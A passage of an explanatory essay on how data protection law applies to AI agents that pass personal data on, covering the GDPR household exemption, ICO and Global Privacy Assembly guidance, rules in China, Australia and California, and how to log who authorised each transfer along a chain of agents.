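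A separate proposal would change the GDPR to clarify, among other things, when organisations have a lawful basis for using personal data for AI. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations can start only once the Parliament has its own position, so the current GDPR rules still apply.

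### Private users and the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a private person's purely personal or household activities. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) discusses this exemption for another device that collects data about bystanders. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the statement in October.

The law firm A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026) summarises the board's view that the exemption may cover someone who shares a video only with a friend, or who uses the glasses for translation in a private setting. The exemption does not cover professional use, or posting footage to an indefinite number of people on a public account.

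By analogy, a person who has an agent translate their dentist's letter and file their claim is probably exempt, and may still be exempt if the letter mentions a relative. The manager is not exempt, even on a personal laptop, because the rota is work. A private user whose agent publishes a friend's medical news on an open website would probably lose the exemption too.

The exemption covers the person, but manufacturers and service providers remain bound by the GDPR, according to A&O Shearman's report of the EDPB's view. These companies may be controllers where they determine the purposes and means of the processing, as when an AI provider analyses images from the glasses to answer a wearer's question. They cannot rely on the wearer's actions to meet their own obligations.

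A cloud model that reads a letter to answer a user's request looks similar. If so, the same agent provider could be a processor when it serves an employer and a controller when it serves someone at home. When a private user's mailbox contains a friend's messages, the friend's only GDPR protection may be the duties of the companies involved.

### The UK position and the November resolution

On 24 November 2026, William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, set out the regulator's expectations for consumer agents in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). He asks organisations that develop, deploy or integrate these agents to build in privacy from the start and to be able to show at any time how they comply with UK data protection law. They should also reduce risks to "users and the wider public", which would include people like the colleague. The ICO says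 it will act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy risks or giving users meaningful controls.

Malcolm acknowledges that some legal questions are new. Permissions that change as an agent works may create security risks, and people may not learn the risks of the actions they authorise. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. It called for evidence from 8 October to 20 November, and will use the responses for both the guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026). The UK's digital regulators also wrote jointly to ministers about personal agents. They want businesses such as telecoms and financial companies to engage with regulators early, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

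The ICO has been more specific about advertising. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* says that the ICO holds organisations responsible even when agents make intermediate decisions. A party's legal role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it, and an advertiser is not automatically responsible for all the processing just because it set the campaign's goal. Reviewing results afterwards is not enough for meaningful oversight. The organisation should know the agent's objectives, the kinds of data it can reach, what it may do, and where a person can intervene. Some human involvement does not necessarily exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions.

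The ICO and the UK's competition regulator also advise users to check what an agent can do without asking, start with its most limited mode, see whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and avoid connecting every account the agent suggests. Malcolm also asks users to think carefully before sharing information about other people. This is good practical advice for someone who wants to be in command, but it depends on settings that the provider designed and can change.

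The Global Privacy Assembly adopted a resolution on privacy-protective agentic AI in Brussels on 16–19 November 2026. HK01's *私隱公署打擊「起底」奪全球執法大獎 牽頭草擬代理式AI私隱決議* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, says Hong Kong's privacy commissioner drafted and sponsored it with other members. The ICO was a co-sponsor. The resolution urges organisations to consider privacy risks when they design or use agents, and encourages developers to study and adopt new ways to deal with those risks. The Assembly's resolutions help set international standards, as Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) notes, but are not binding law.

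### Binding rules elsewhere

Few binding rules outside Europe mention AI agents. Privacy authorities from the G7 countries and the EU discussed agents in June 2026 but issued no joint statement about them, according to Mondaq's *G7 Data Protection And Privacy Authorities Discuss Key Data Protection Issues*.

In May 2026, China issued what Buza and Giardini call implementation opinions on the standardised development of intelligent agents. Such opinions usually set policy for officials and industry and do not by themselves create penalties for companies. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is binding and more directly relevant to outbound data. Under Article 23, an organisation that gives someone's personal information to another independent organisation must tell that person which organisation will receive it and why, and obtain their separate consent. Read literally, this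 could require the employer to ask for the colleague's consent, although lawyers disagree about whether consent is needed when the processing has another legal basis.

Australia and California have new binding rules on automated decisions, which Min describes in *The ADM moment*. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. From 1 January 2027, California enforces rules that require businesses to give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions, offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and explain the outcome.

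Min argues that privacy law will govern agents more than AI law will. This seems right for outbound transfers, but the new rules in Australia and California probably have much the same gap as Article 22. They cover decisions an organisation makes about a person, and sending the colleague's note is not usually one.

### Whether the user or the organisation should carry the duty

Some designs, such as GAAP, give the user's commands priority. The user often knows best what is sensitive and often bears the consequences of a disclosure. Employers and providers have their own interests, so an agent they control may share whatever suits them.

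Regulators mostly put the duty on organisations because organisations choose or build the system and can test it. A user cannot inspect a cloud provider's servers, check how long a scheduling company keeps a file, or renegotiate either company's terms. The evidence on oversharing also suggests that many users would handle the duty badly on their own.

The case that the Data Protection Commission describes partly supports both arguments. Several companies had planned to train AI models on data taken from private messages through agents and similar tools. The regulator told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. If the matter had been left to users, each would have had to find and change a setting, and the people who wrote to them would have had no setting to change. But the case also gives users a reason to distrust the companies, which dropped the plan only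 after the regulator stepped in.

Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that an agent that devises its own steps towards an open-ended goal strains privacy law's assumptions about consent and purpose limitation, the rule that organisations collect data for a stated purpose and do not reuse it for incompatible ones. The user cannot give informed consent to a step that nobody has thought of, and the organisation cannot easily document it. This is a reason to narrow the agent's task, whoever carries the duty.

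The two views conflict less if permission and refusal work differently. On a private device, the user's refusal should be final, but the provider should still have its own duties when the user gives permission. At work, the employer can forbid a transfer that the manager wants. An employee's refusal has less force than a private user's, because the employer can tell someone else to make a lawful transfer that the manager refused.

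It is harder to decide whether the colleague should have a veto. If everyone mentioned in an email could block its transfer, agents and people could hardly handle ordinary mail. The GDPR gives data subjects rights such as access and, in some cases, objection, but no general veto. It relies on the controller to have a lawful basis and send no more than necessary. This is workable, but the colleague has to trust that the employer has met these obligations, so it is important that someone can check.

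### Showing who authorised a transfer

A log that names only the logged-in user can lead people to blame the wrong person. According to the AEPD, an agent's access to personal data can result from the system's design, its configuration (such as a scheduled job), or a user's prompt. If the IT department sets up a nightly job under a manager's account, the log may show the manager sending data at 3 a.m.

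For a proper version of the rota task, a record that traces the transfer to a decision could contain the following entries, all invented.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and in what capacity | The shift manager, for the employer |
| What allowed it | Company rule 12: shift restrictions may go to the scheduling company, but not the reasons |
| What started it | The manager's prompt, not a scheduled job |
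| What left | Names, shift times and "no night shifts" |
| Who received it, where and in what role | The scheduling company, in Ireland, as processor |
| Purpose and expiry | November's rota, until 30 November |
| Chain of delegation | Manager, laptop agent, scheduling company's agent |

The last row matters when agents pass work to each other. For example, the scheduling company's agent might ask a third company's agent to text the staff their shifts. If the laptop agent used the manager's password, the other companies' logs would show the manager acting in person. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a published internet standard, lets a digital pass name the person and, separately, the agent acting for them. The pass can also list the earlier agents by nesting one entry inside another.

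Under that standard, however, the earlier names are only information and do not limit access. Other software has to make sure that permissions don't grow along the way. If P₀ is the set of transfers the employer allows the manager to make, and each agent i receives a permission Pᵢ, the last agent should be able to make only the transfers in

P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

The texting company could then receive names, phone numbers and shift times, but not the restriction on night work, unless every link in the chain allowed it.

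The chain also crosses company boundaries, where the employer's log ends. The GDPR requires a processor to get the controller's authorisation before bringing in another processor, and to pass on the same data protection duties by contract. An agent that recruits another company's agent mid-task could break this rule within seconds. The AEPD notes that outside services may also keep personal data in their own logs or their agents' memories, so the employer needs contracts that let it obtain those records and have the data deleted. If each handover has a 95% chance of leaving a complete record, a chain of five handovers has only a 77% chance of being completely recorded (0.95⁵).

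EU law does not explicitly require a record this detailed for ordinary agents. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use these systems to retain any logs they control for at least six months. The GDPR's record of processing activities lists categories of data and recipients, which is too general to show who authorised a particular upload. But the GDPR also requires controllers to be able to show that they comply, and an employer without a record of individual transfers would struggle to do that after a complaint.

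Such a log itself contains personal data. The AEPD warns that agents' logs can contain information about users, data subjects and even people whose data should not be there, and that organisations must be able to handle requests from them. The manager's prompts may also be subject to access requests. This is another reason to keep the documents themselves out of the log and to let few people read it.

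The log also gives the colleague some control over her data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who ask a controller who received their data are generally entitled to the recipients' identities, not just categories such as "service providers". If the employer kept proper records, she could find out whether the scheduling company had received her note and ask that company to erase it, but she would first have to suspect that an agent had sent it.
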